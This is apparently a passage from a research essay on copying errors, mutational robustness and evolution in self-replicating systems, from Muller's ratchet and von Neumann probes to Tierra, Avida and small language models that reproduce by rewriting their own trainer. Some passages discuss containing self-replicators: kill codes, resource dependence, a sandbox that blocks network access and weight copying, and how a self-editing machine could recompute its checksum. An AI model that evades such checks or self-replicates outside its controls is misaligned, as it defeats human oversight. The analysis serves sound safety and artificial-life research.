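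Eigen's formula assumes that the population is infinitely large, that errors almost never recreate the best sequence, and that all other sequences are equally inferior but alive. Wilke objected to the last assumption because real organisms have lethal mutants, and he cited a proof that an error threshold exists only when no mutants are lethal. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that the proof assumes all genotypes form a single chain in which each can mutate only into its neighbours. When they allowed mutation in many directions at once, a high share of lethal mutants produced an error threshold in a model that otherwise had none.

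Their setting is closer to a real description, which can change at any of its symbols. But if every error is lethal, the best type has no living competitors, and extinction is the only danger. To calculate an error threshold for an AI lineage, we therefore need to know how well its altered copies reproduce, as well as the length of its description and its error rate.

### Damage that accumulates

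Slightly harmful copying errors can do a lineage more harm in the long run than lethal ones. A lethal error disappears with the offspring that carries it, but a slightly harmful one can pass to the next generation, where further errors may add to it.

Suppose that in an infinitely large population each offspring receives *U* new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction *h*. A fraction exp(−*U*) of an undamaged parent's offspring then receive an undamaged description. For undamaged individuals to remain a constant share of the population, the average individual must therefore have exp(−*U*) times as many offspring as an undamaged one. This result does not depend on *h*, because selection removes milder mutations more slowly, so the average individual carries more of them.

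That average is *U*/*h*. If mutations occur independently and each multiplies reproduction by 1 − *h*, the number per individual follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events. In a population of *N*, the expected number of individuals with no harmful mutations is then

*N* exp(−*U*/*h*).

The table applies this to a population of 10,000 in which one offspring in ten, roughly, receives a new harmful mutation (*U* = 0.1).

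| Harm per mutation, *h* | Average mutations carried, *U*/*h* | Expected undamaged individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lethal) | 0.1, counted at birth | About 9,050 |
| 0.1 | 1 | About 3,680 |
| 0.02 | 5 | About 67 |
| 0.01 | 10 | About 0.45 |

If every mutation is lethal, about 950 of every 10,000 newborns die and the rest are as fit as their ancestors. If each mutation instead reduces fitness by 1%, the expected number of individuals without mutations is less than one, so they soon disappear by chance. When offspring have only one parent and later mutations almost never reverse earlier ones, the population has no way to replace them. Individuals with one mutation are then the fittest, and in time they disappear too.

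Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Genetic drift causes it, so it requires a finite population, whereas Wilke points out that the error threshold exists even in an infinite one. A larger population slows the ratchet. To have 100 undamaged individuals when each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, a population would need about 2.2 million members.

The decline can be slow. Even if selection removed no mutations, reproduction in the last row of the table would fall by only *Uh*, or 0.1%, per generation, and would take about 700 generations to halve. Even milder mutations accumulate more freely but do less harm, so the worst mutations for a lineage are those mild enough to escape selection but harmful enough to add up. Unlike organisms, a lineage of programs can be restored from an early version if someone has kept one.

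If nothing interrupts the ratchet, it can end in mutational meltdown, which Michael Lynch and colleagues analysed in 1993. Suppose an undamaged parent leaves 1.5 surviving offspring and each mutation reduces that number by 1%. The population can stay at its full size through the first 40 mutations, because parents still more than replace themselves. After the forty-first, the average parent leaves fewer than one surviving offspring, and the population begins to shrink. A smaller population loses its least damaged members faster, which speeds up the decline until the population dies out. Hintze saw meltdowns in model populations that passed on their weights with random changes.

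Accumulated damage can also make a lineage more fragile. In simulations by Wylie and Shakhnovich, mutations weakened a cell's proteins, and a protein that was already unstable unfolded more easily at the next mutation. Small populations died out at mutation rates that large ones survived. About 30% of mutations compensated for earlier damage, but most of these barely improved reproduction.

### Robustness and the supply of new variants

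Robustness keeps altered copies alive, but it does not necessarily help a lineage evolve, and in the short run it can hinder evolution. If nine mutations in ten change nothing about the machine, selection can act on only one in ten.

Over many generations, harmless mutations can lead to new designs. Suppose change A does nothing by itself, and change B is useful only in a machine that already has A. In a robust lineage, A can become common by genetic drift, and some later copy may then acquire B. If A is instead lethal on its own, the lineage can reach the combination only when both errors occur in the same copy. With *u* = 0.0002, the chance of this is at most one in 25 million per offspring.

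Biologists call a set of descriptions a neutral network if they all work equally well and are linked by single changes. As a population spreads through the network, its members come within one mutation of different new designs. Andreas Wagner used this idea in 2008 to explain how robustness and evolvability can go together in RNA molecules. An RNA sequence that tolerates most mutations has few new shapes one mutation away. But when many sequences produce the same shape, a population can spread widely among them, and its members together can reach many new shapes.

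In 2010 Jeremy Draghi and colleagues found in a mathematical model that robustness to mutation can either speed up or slow down adaptation, depending on the population size, the mutation rate and the alternatives available through mutation. Robustness can help when each individual can reach only some of the possible new forms by mutation, because harmless mutations make the population more varied, and a varied population can reach more forms than a uniform one. If every individual could reach all of the forms, harmless mutations would only slow adaptation.

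Tolerance of disturbances and tolerance of mutations are different properties, but they can evolve together. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (2023) describes simulated organisms that perform logical operations despite noise. Many evolved error-correcting codes, which use redundant signals to recover the right answer when some signals are wrong. Most mutations killed organisms without such codes, but only a small percentage killed organisms with them. Organisms with the codes survived three successive mutations as often as the others survived one. Making a machine's body more reliable may therefore also make its description more tolerant of mutations.

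### Why copying tends to become more accurate

Copy fidelity can itself evolve. Suppose all errors are lethal in the 1,800-symbol replicator, and a variant appears with half the error rate. 84% of its copies are exact, up from 70%, so it leaves about 20% more viable offspring in every generation and soon takes over. Selection favors the variant because more of its offspring survive now, even if the population would later have benefited from more variation. Hintze cites earlier work showing that selection can lower mutation rates even when higher ones would be better in the long term.

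An error-prone variant can still spread occasionally if it produces a very useful mutation. Its descendants inherit both the mutation and the bad copier, and for a while the benefit may outweigh the extra losses from copying errors.

The gain from better copying shrinks as errors become rare. At two errors per million symbols, halving the error rate gives the same replicator an advantage of about 0.2%. A cell spends time and energy on the enzymes that check and repair its DNA, and eventually the extra time and energy needed for a further improvement outweigh the benefit. Genetic drift also sets a limit, because chance usually outweighs an advantage smaller than about one divided by the population size. Organisms therefore settle at mutation rates above zero. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, put the average copying error rate in human DNA at about one in 100 million.

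Software may have no such minimum error rate. Exact copying is often the way to duplicate a file that takes the fewest resources, so an AI lineage need not use more to copy itself accurately. Hintze argues that a language model, unlike an organism, can lower its mutation rate to zero, and some of his model populations did so.

### Would self-replicating space probes break down?

Probes that could mine asteroids, build copies of themselves and send them to other stars might fill the galaxy within a few million years, yet nobody has found one in the solar system. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests that this is because errors build up over the generations until the probes can no longer reproduce.

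In his illustrative model, each probe works 95% as well as its parent. As probes deteriorate, they take longer to build offspring, and they stop building them when performance falls to 10% of the original level, after 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart and probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, the expansion covers its first 100 light years in 29,000 years, takes another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never gets beyond 225 light years.

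A worn or inaccurate machine tool makes a slightly worse tool, which makes a worse one still. Kowald stresses that this decline happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. The nearest parallel among AI systems is a model that trains its successor on its own output.

Kowald bases the idea on living cells. Ribosomes, which build proteins, contain proteins that earlier ribosomes built. Mathematical models from the 1970s showed that if ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. But above a critical accuracy, the error rate stabilizes, and cells normally operate in that range.

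Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to reproduce indefinitely. He argues that they would choose not to, because extra quality control slows replication and designers with limited lifespans would care mostly about nearby stars. His explanation therefore depends on every civilisation that builds probes having these preferences. The model assumes the 5% loss, so it provides no evidence about whether real machines would decline. It also assumes that all probes in a generation are equally bad. If some were better built, they would reproduce sooner and more often, which might slow or stop the decline.

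Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations would preserve the description. This does not answer Kowald, whose probes fail even with a perfect description. Ellery also suggests precise measurement and calibration, which does address the problem, because a probe that checks its tools against a fixed physical standard, such as a wavelength of light, need not pass on its parent's inaccuracies. Ellery does not calculate how accurate the calibration would have to be.

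### Codes that detect and correct errors

The case for exact copying is much stronger when the thing being copied is digital. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that a mutation might remove the limits on a probe's reproduction and turn the probes into a kind of cancer. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, answered that a simple checksum might make every mutated probe stillborn. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the copy contains an error.

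Wiley estimates that filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. Suppose the probes used the bad copier from the first example, so that 30 billion copies were faulty. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random error in 4.3 billion, so about seven faulty probes would pass. With a 64-bit checksum, the chance of any passing is about one in 600 million. Rejecting every faulty copy makes the probes as fragile as possible to mutation, but they would still spread if each made two offspring.

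An error-correcting code repairs the copy instead of rejecting it. In the simplest case, the machine stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and reads each group of three by majority. *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (2022) applies this code to genomes. At an error rate of 0.0002 per bit, the machine misreads a group about once in eight million times. About one in 4,600 copies of a 1,800-bit message would then contain an error, compared with three in ten without the code.

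The machine has to correct the groups every time it copies them. If it takes the majority only when it reads the instructions, single errors stay in the stored description and accumulate. After 100 generations, about two of the 1,800 message bits would be wrong on average. Correcting only during reading provides mutational robustness without the increase in copy fidelity that comes from correcting during copying.

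Engineers have codes that are more efficient than tripling the description. Ellery and Eiben describe one used on spacecraft, which adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. They report that space systems routinely achieve one error per billion bits, and they would like self-replicating machines to reach one per 10¹⁵. Long descriptions need such low rates. A terabyte file copied at one error per billion bits would contain about 8,000 errors, but at one per 10¹⁵, only about one copy in 125 would contain any. Engineers can reduce the error rate exponentially by adding layers of coding, while the overhead grows only linearly.

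The protective machinery can itself fail. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, discuss a "kill" code that disables any new probe whose mutations exceed an acceptable margin. They compare it to the self-destruction of damaged cells, which sometimes fails and allows cancer, and note that a mutation could make the kill code less effective. The margin is also a risk if each probe compares its offspring with itself instead of with the original design, because a long series of acceptable changes can then take the lineage arbitrarily far from that design.

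Ellery and Eiben planned their codes for a self-replicating machine on the Moon. Their design also makes the machines depend on salt from Earth and metals from a central supply, so that people could stop reproduction by withholding either. They concede that their codes may have only slowed evolution, since a large enough population will eventually produce an error they don't catch.

Codes also give no protection against deliberate changes. A machine that rewrites its own description can calculate a new checksum for the new version, and its offspring will preserve the edit as accurately as they would have the original. To prevent this, someone outside the lineage would have to keep the reference copy or control which new versions may run.

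## What self-copying programs did when they were allowed to mutate

Designers of self-copying space probes want to keep their machines from evolving, but researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems inside computers, usually want theirs to evolve. Since the 1980s they have created small simulated worlds in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Researchers can use these experiments to measure what share of mutations a replicator survives, which they can't work out from the mathematics of copying error.

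The main worlds differ in what a replicator copies, where inherited changes come from, and what keeps one copy from wrecking another.

| World | What a replicator copies | Where inherited changes come from | What protects a copy from its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langton's loops (1984) | Instructions that circulate in a loop of cells | Nowhere, because the copies are exact | Nothing |
| Evoloops (1999) | The same | Collisions between loops | Grid rules that let many loops survive a collision |
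| Tierra (1991) | Its whole program | Random errors | Neighbours can read and run its code but not overwrite it |
| Avida (1993) | Its whole program | Random copying errors | A separate memory, until a neighbour's offspring replaces it |
| Digital primordial soups (2024 and 2026) | Its own bytes, which it writes over a partner | Random errors and partial overwriting | Nothing |

### Loops on a grid

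In 1984 Christopher Langton replaced von Neumann's enormous machine with a small loop of cells. Instructions circulate inside the loop, which uses them twice, as von Neumann's machine does. It carries them out to build a new loop, then copies them into that loop. The offspring are exact copies, so Langton's loops spread but do not evolve. The remains of inactive loops eventually clog the grid.

*Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, a review by Hiroki Sayama and Chrystopher Nehaniv, describes how Sayama made the loops evolve by changing the rules of the grid. He first added a "dissolving" state, which a cell enters when it meets a situation the rules do not cover. The state spreads through the connected cells and erases them, so a broken loop disappears and frees its space. He then rewrote the rules to cover many more situations, so that a loop often survives a collision.

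A collision during copying can change the instructions, and a loop that survives the change passes it on. Disturbances often become mutations because the instructions circulate inside the loop's body. Loops that reproduce faster leave more descendants, although Sayama programmed no measure of fitness. The grid is deterministic, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same evolutionary history.

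McMullin had worried that self-reproducing machines that are free to interact would wreck each other. Evoloops do wreck each other, but enough survive for selection to work. Their design is based on Langton's loops and differs most in how the surrounding grid handles accidents. Much of the earlier loops' fragility therefore came from the grid they ran on.

The loops shrank as they evolved, as we would expect when a shorter description takes less time to copy. Salzberg and Sayama sequenced every loop that appeared in some simulations and found that the loops kept changing long after they had reached their minimum size. But in nearly all evolving grids of this kind, one or a few successful types eventually dominate. Changing the environment during a run may postpone this, though perhaps not indefinitely.

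Von Neumann's own machine has been tested less thoroughly. In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv altered its tape. Some changes stopped reproduction, some were harmless and passed to the offspring, and some made later generations more complex. They chose the changes by hand, so this shows that each result is possible, but not how common it is. Von Neumann's grid has no source of random variation, and in 2024 Sayama and Nehaniv still listed evolution in a population of his machines as an open problem.

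### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray started his virtual world, Tierra, with one program he had written. As Taylor (2014) describes in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, the program copied itself, one instruction at a time, into an empty part of the computer's memory. The original and the copy then did the same, and the programs kept multiplying until the memory was full. After that, the system removed older programs to make room for new ones. Occasional random copying errors supplied the mutations.

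Ray designed Tierra's programming language to tolerate such errors. In ordinary machine code, many instructions contain a numerical address, and one wrong digit sends the program to the wrong place. Ray's language had only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another part of its code, a program searched for a matching pattern of instructions that served only as markers. A mutated instruction was therefore always another valid instruction, though not necessarily a useful one.

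The programs evolved to copy themselves faster. Some also lost their own copying code and became parasites, short programs that reproduced by running a longer neighbour's. Resistant hosts evolved in response, and so did "hyperparasites", which exploited the parasites. All this depended on Ray's memory protection, which let programs read each other's code but not overwrite it. There would have been no parasites if programs couldn't read their neighbours' code, and a parasite might have destroyed its host if it could overwrite it.

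In every run of Tierra, the only new programs that eventually appeared were variants that reproduced no better or worse than the existing ones. Fragility does not explain this, because viable variants kept appearing. Taylor argues that it happened because Tierra offered too few possibilities. The language allowed only certain kinds of interaction, the basic structure of a program could not change, and the environment was little more than empty space. He doubts that larger populations and longer runs would be enough to fix this.

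In Avida, which Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Chris Adami developed in 1993, each program runs on its own virtual processor and can reproduce faster by solving computational problems that the experimenter has chosen. In one experiment, the environment rewarded nine progressively harder functions, and programs evolved complex functions by building on simpler ones. The complex functions evolved when the simpler ones were useful too. This bears directly on the argument from fragility, which assumes that nearly every route to a new form passes through a machine that doesn't work.

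Avida's programs can also reproduce despite frequent copying errors. *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?* describes a population of 5,000 that reproduced for 14,000 generations with 0.75 miscopied instructions per offspring. By the formula for copy fidelity, only about 47% of offspring would be exact copies at that rate.

In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) estimate that between several per cent and tens of per cent of mutations to programs in artificial-life languages leave the program working, compared with a fraction of one per cent in x86, the machine language of most desktop computers. They also cite research suggesting that populations evolve best when between 10% and 40% of mutations are neutral.

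Tolerance of mutation can evolve, as Claus Wilke and colleagues showed with Avida in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors in identical environments, but gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

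The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the rate was high enough, which is the "survival of the flattest" that theory predicts. The researchers tested only pairs with a large difference in speed, so the results do not show how often a higher mutation rate leads to robust programs. But nobody designed the winners to be robust, and they evolved from the same ancestors as the fragile programs they defeated.

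Wilke and Adami (2003) add that greater robustness can raise a population's average reproductive success even while its individual members become slower copiers.

### Tests of von Neumann's architecture

Most programs in Tierra and Avida reproduce by reading their own code from beginning to end and writing out a copy, so the same instructions serve as both body and description. Barry McMullin and two colleagues wrote programs that separated the two, as von Neumann had proposed, and let them mutate.

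*Analysing the Mutational Pathways of a von Neumann Self-reproducer* (Hasegawa and McMullin, 2013) describes a program for Avida that is divided into a working segment and a description. The working segment contains a table that translates each symbol of the description into an instruction for the offspring.

Hasegawa and McMullin listed the possible single mutations of this program and used an automated tool to find which mutants could reproduce. The "vast majority" could not, a minority could, and the tool was unable to classify the rest. They did not give percentages. The result agrees with von Neumann's guess that a random mutation is "most probably lethal", but their program had no optional part like his D, where mutations can be harmless.

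A single mutation could turn the program into an ordinary self-copier. This mutant was viable, but it reproduced by reading its whole code and no longer used the description to build anything. McMullin and Hasegawa concluded in *Von Neumann Redux* that von Neumann's architecture was evolutionarily unstable in this version of Avida.

The population evolved a simpler way to reproduce, probably because of how Avida works. Von Neumann used a separate description partly because inspecting a working part might set it off and change it. A program in Avida can read an instruction without running it, so it can copy itself directly and safely. Decoding a description there takes extra work and brings no immediate advantage.

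The same architecture failed more severely in Tierra, as Baugh and McMullin (2012) reported in *The Emergence of Pathological Constructors When Implementing the von Neumann Architecture*. Their program filled the memory with a stable population when nothing mutated, but mutation produced programs that rapidly built large numbers of short, sterile offspring. These "pathological constructors" could become so productive that their offspring displaced every working program and the population collapsed.

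Baugh and McMullin switched off each kind of mutation in turn. The collapse seemed to depend on mutations that deleted long stretches of code. It happened like this:

1. A parent decodes its intact description and builds an offspring with a working body.
2. While the parent is copying the description, a deletion removes a large piece of it.
3. The offspring therefore has a sound body and a much shorter description.
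4. Because the description is short, the offspring can process it quickly, and it turns out one defective program after another until the system removes it.

In an ordinary self-copier, a large deletion would usually hit the copying code, and the damaged offspring could do nothing. Von Neumann's architecture delays the damage by one generation, because a program with a ruined description still has a working body, and only the offspring it builds from that description have damaged bodies. The delay gives the program time to do harm.

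The simple survival formula leaves out this danger. It counts only offspring that can reproduce, which is reasonable if sterile offspring don't affect the rest of the population. But in Tierra they take up memory and processing time. The system also removes older programs first when memory runs short, so new sterile programs can displace older working ones. Testing new programs and deleting the sterile ones immediately might have prevented the collapse, even if mutations were just as harmful.

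### Replicators from random code

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes instead of hand-written replicators like those used by Ray and the designers of Avida. Its "primordial soup" contained 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and then separated the halves. A running program could write to its own code and its partner's, so a program that happened to copy its bytes over its partner's had reproduced.

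Replicators took over the soup in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. Switching off random mutation made little difference, because the programs kept altering each other. Replicators were rarely present from the start, since only 3 out of 1,000 runs of 128 rounds ended in a takeover.

Nothing protects a new replicator in this soup. When the researchers added one working replicator to a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. Half the time a replicator is the second program in its pair, so its partner's code runs first and may overwrite it. Once replicators become common, though, most pairs are copies of the same program, so an overwritten copy is often replaced by another like it. Replicators can therefore survive as a population even when each one is easy to destroy.

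A follow-up in *BFF* by the same Google team (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) found that random changes can produce replicators faster than interaction between programs does, provided that useful bytes are common enough. This corrected the team's earlier conclusion that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify each other. Interaction is still necessary for replicators to spread. The follow-up used a test that could detect a single replicator before it spread. The test ran each candidate with random partners for five generations and checked that at least 48 of its 64 bytes survived reliably.

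Their measurements also show how strongly the chance of finding a replicator depends on the mix of symbols:

| How the researchers produced the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Half the bytes instructions, half inactive | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

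Replicators were about 300 times as common among random programs in the last row as in the first, even though the language and the length of the programs were the same. An argument that treats all possible programs as equally likely can therefore badly misjudge how often a real process produces a working one.

The programming language also affects whether replicators arise by chance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. They saw none arise, even in a modified version where 25 bytes are enough. But when they added a hand-written replicator to either version, its descendants often took over quickly, so replicators may still spread in a language where they almost never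 arise by chance.

### How replicators became less fragile

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened after replication began in a soup of 524,288 programs. Each program was 32 bytes long and written in the machine language of the Z80, a real microprocessor. In every round, each program had a one in 64 chance of having one of its bytes replaced with a random one. The researchers divided the population into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate. A program that gave correct answers was more likely to interact with others, but it still had to copy itself.

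The first successful replicators were long chains of instructions in which each pair copied two bytes. They filled the whole program, so nearly any mutation could damage the copying machinery, and there was no room to calculate anything. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell.

A more compact type later replaced them. It used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, plus a few bytes to set it up. The rest of the program could change or hold code for solving the task. This matches von Neumann's distinction between the machinery of reproduction and D, the optional part. If the copying machinery took up 8 of the 32 bytes, three-quarters of random single-byte changes would fall outside it.

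The researchers tested 100 programs of each type after one, four and eight mutations. At all three levels, the compact replicators kept working significantly more often than the long chains. The compact replicators took over even when there were no tasks, though more slowly, so their robustness seems to have been an advantage in itself. The population became less fragile even though no one was selecting for robustness.

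This did not happen in every version of the language. When the researchers removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. The loop was less robust than the block copier but more robust than the chains. It reliably took over only when programs had tasks to solve. Without tasks, it had not fully displaced the chains after ten million rounds.

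Progress on the tasks also depended on how the groups were connected. Isolated groups solved nothing harder than a straight-line formula. When 5% of interactions were with programs from the whole population, the solution to an easy task could spread to a group with a harder task and serve as a starting point. Without these intermediate steps, having many viable variants was not enough.

The programs solved more of the hard tasks when the researchers built exact copying into the system instead of leaving programs to evolve their own way of copying. Random mutation was then the only source of change. Programs no longer had to use part of their 32 bytes for reproduction, and copying no longer damaged what they had already evolved.

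### Random edits to ordinary software

Artificial-life researchers often choose programming languages that tolerate mutation, but ordinary software can tolerate it too, even though programmers don't choose languages for that reason. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, including web servers, compression tools and simple sorting routines. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests, and 21.2% did in the least robust case.

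Weak tests could explain this, because they can miss faults. For one sorting program, 84.8% of altered versions passed when they only had to compile and run without crashing. The researchers therefore edited only code that the tests actually ran, and compared programs with weaker and stronger tests. For the sorting programs, whose tests covered all of their code, an average of 26.7% of altered versions still passed. The researchers also examined 35 passing versions of one sorting program, and all of them sorted correctly. Many printed different spacing or changed an internal value that no longer mattered.

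Such changes can accumulate. Schulte and colleagues started with another sorting program and kept adding random edits, discarding versions that failed. After 250 successful edits, the programs still worked and had become more tolerant of further edits. Working programs linked by such edits form the kind of neutral network that may help a population reach new designs. In a separate experiment, they planted bugs in 11 programs and produced 5,000 altered versions of each, without using the tests that would reveal the bug. For eight programs, at least one version happened to fix the bug.

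Later work supports the main finding but shows how quickly the harm from random edits accumulates. In *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023) studied ten Java programs with up to 500,000 lines of code. Between 12% and 34% of single-statement edits passed the tests, but only 2% to 6% of sequences of five edits did. That is still more than would pass if the edits acted independently, since even a 34% chance of passing per edit would give all five only about a 0.5% chance. Some later edits may do no harm because they affect code that earlier edits have already made irrelevant.

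A mutation can also leave a program's output unchanged because it occurs deep inside the program. Langdon (2024) found in *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* that over 53% of altered versions of an image-processing program compiled and produced the same output as the original. Changes more than 30 nested function calls deep almost never affected the output.

Ordinary programs can tolerate changes to their data as well as mutations in their code. In *Correctness Attraction* (2016), researchers changed numbers while programs were running. The sorting program quicksort still gave the correct output after 77.6% of the changes that added one to an integer and 76.9% of those that subtracted one. Across the programs they studied, setting an integer to zero did somewhat more harm on average. Von Neumann's machine, where a stray pulse can erase a wire, is a poor guide to how software responds to a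 small fault.

### Why computer viruses have not evolved in the same way

Iliopoulos and colleagues reported that self-evolving malicious software had still not appeared, although computer viruses seem to offer a much larger experiment: they copy themselves, there are many of them, and security software removes those it recognizes. Over 700,000 new malicious programs came out in 2007 alone, and as far as the researchers knew, people had designed all of them. Some viruses changed their appearance as they spread, but each copy kept the same basic functions.

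Accidental mutations sometimes survived. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a virus that went on replicating after random corruption changed a nonessential part of its code. A fault in Microsoft Word also produced thousands of corrupted variants of viruses written as document macros. Many could still copy themselves, because Word skipped the damaged lines and the copying command remained intact. None of these variants is known to have led to a long series of useful changes.

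Iliopoulos and colleagues blame the brittleness of machine code. That is hard to reconcile with Schulte and colleagues' finding that 39.6% of edits to assembly code, a readable form of machine code, passed the tests. Schulte's dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, extended the finding to executable files. The results probably differ because Schulte's edits rearranged complete instructions that already worked somewhere in the program, whereas an arbitrary change to the underlying bytes can produce an invalid instruction or a wrong address. Petke and colleagues found a smaller difference of this kind in Java, where edits to complete statements passed the tests three times as often as edits to single lines of text.

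Viruses also had little variation for selection to act on. Computers normally copy files exactly, so most copies of a virus are identical, even if its code could tolerate errors. In Avida, by contrast, half of a program's offspring may carry a copying error. The absence of evolved viruses is therefore weak evidence that ordinary code is too fragile to evolve, since accurate copying would also explain it. A language model that rewrites its own program can make errors as it writes. It may put a plausible piece of code in the wrong place, which is closer to Schulte's edits than to a corrupted byte.

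## Small language models rebuilt from an inherited program

Hintze tested this kind of copying with very small language models. Each model had memorized the program that trains such a model, and it reproduced by writing that program out, with its errors serving as mutations.

### How a model writes out its offspring

A language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't copy itself the way a program in Tierra does. Exact copies of the weight file would give selection nothing to act on, so the models in this experiment inherit a short text instead. One generation goes like this:

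1. A computer runs the text as a program in the language Python. This program writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The trainer builds a new network and trains it to reproduce the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time.
3. The computer gives the trained network a fixed opening phrase, and the network responds by writing a text, which becomes the offspring's description.
4. The computer runs the new text, and the cycle repeats.

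Mutations occur at the third step because the computer picks each byte at random, weighted by the network's probabilities. If the correct byte has a probability of 99.98%, the computer picks a wrong one about once in 5,000 bytes. The offspring's network then learns the text with the error in it.

The text has the same two uses as in von Neumann's design. The computer follows it as instructions, and the network copies it. The other parts of his machine have less exact counterparts here.

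| Von Neumann's machine | Hintze's replicators |
|---|---|
| Description | The inherited text |
| Constructor, A | The Python interpreter, which runs the text, and the trainer |
| Copier, B | The trained network, which writes the text from memory |
| Control, C | Outside software that starts each step |
| Optional machinery, D | Comments, a story or a game strategy added to the text |

Each of these networks can write only the text it has learned, unlike von Neumann's copier, which could copy any description. A changed text can still be copied, because every generation trains a new network on the new text. The Python interpreter is not inherited and applies the same rules to every text. A mutation therefore can't start the chain McMullin described, in which a changed constructor decodes its own description wrongly and builds a constructor different from itself.

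Hintze calls the surrounding software "the box". It supplies the interpreter, the computing power, the opening phrase and the random choice of bytes. It also blocks internet access and keeps each replicator out of the others' folders, so an offspring can't skip the text and copy its parent's weights.

*From Idea to Reality* quotes von Neumann's remark that it is meaningless to call an automaton reliable without saying where it operates. This also applies to these replicators, because their mutation rates in the experiments depend on both the networks and the box. If the box always took the most probable byte, a well-trained network would make almost no errors.

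### Three generations of copies

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestor of each lineage and ran the experiments, while Hintze directed it and checked the results. The simplest ancestor was 1,791 bytes long. Its network had about 1.2 million weights and the same kinds of parts as a large language model.

Even if a machine makes a working copy of itself, that copy's own copies may be unable to reproduce. In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) describe earlier networks that predicted their own weights. After some generations of imperfect copying, these networks could no longer do the other task their designers had given them.

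Hintze therefore followed the simplest replicator for three generations. Each model wrote 20 offspring texts, and the first one that worked started the next generation. The three models produced 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other 17 texts contained wrong bytes, and none worked. In one, an error changed the filename the program used to save its network, so the box couldn't find the file.

With 72% of copies exact, the copying formula gives about 0.0002 errors per byte, and a parent needs about 1.4 offspring to produce one exact copy on average. This estimate comes from only 60 copies, so the true requirement could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7, still far below the 20 offspring each parent made.

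Seventeen failures don't prove that every mutation is lethal. If one faulty copy in ten worked, a sample of 17 would still contain no working copy about one time in six. But we would expect a very high share of mutations to be lethal, because the text was almost all code and had no optional part.

The errors were also single wrong bytes, which software tolerates less well than the rearranged instructions that Schulte and colleagues tested. The small network had learned only its own text, so it was unlikely to make the more plausible mistakes of a large language model.

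Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments to find out whether a mutation can pass to later generations. The network has to copy the comments, but the computer ignores them. An error garbled a word in one comment without doing any damage, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the garbled word. One of those offspring had 20 of its own, and they all inherited it too.

The comments made up about 36% of the longer text. If errors fall evenly, adding these useless comments was enough to raise mutational robustness from about zero to about a third. Since a designer can set robustness by adding padding, a robustness figure is weak evidence about language models in general.

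### A population that came to copy more accurately

Garbled comments show that mutations are heritable, but selection can't use them to improve a replicator. Hintze needed mutations that would change a replicator gradually, so he had Claude write one that could still work after errors changed its settings. These settings included the size of the network, the number of training steps and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

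The trainer calculated the settings from 48 short lines of arithmetic. Each line raised or lowered one number slightly, and the trainer skipped any line it couldn't read, so a garbled line shifted a setting a little but never stopped the program. Ray had built a similar tolerance into Tierra's language.

The starting settings were deliberately poor. Only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies, which for a 2,750-byte text means roughly one wrong byte in 950.

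A hundred of these replicators then competed. Each had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. Training its own network used part of that budget, and each offspring took another trillion operations. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. A variant could spread only by making more offspring or by having more of them work.

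The average parent had 24 offspring, of which 5.5%, or about 1.3, were exact copies, barely more than the one it needed to replace itself. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 replicators could reproduce, but two mutations then kept the population from dying out.

| Replicator | Main change | Training cost (trillion operations) | Exact copies among its offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | None | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
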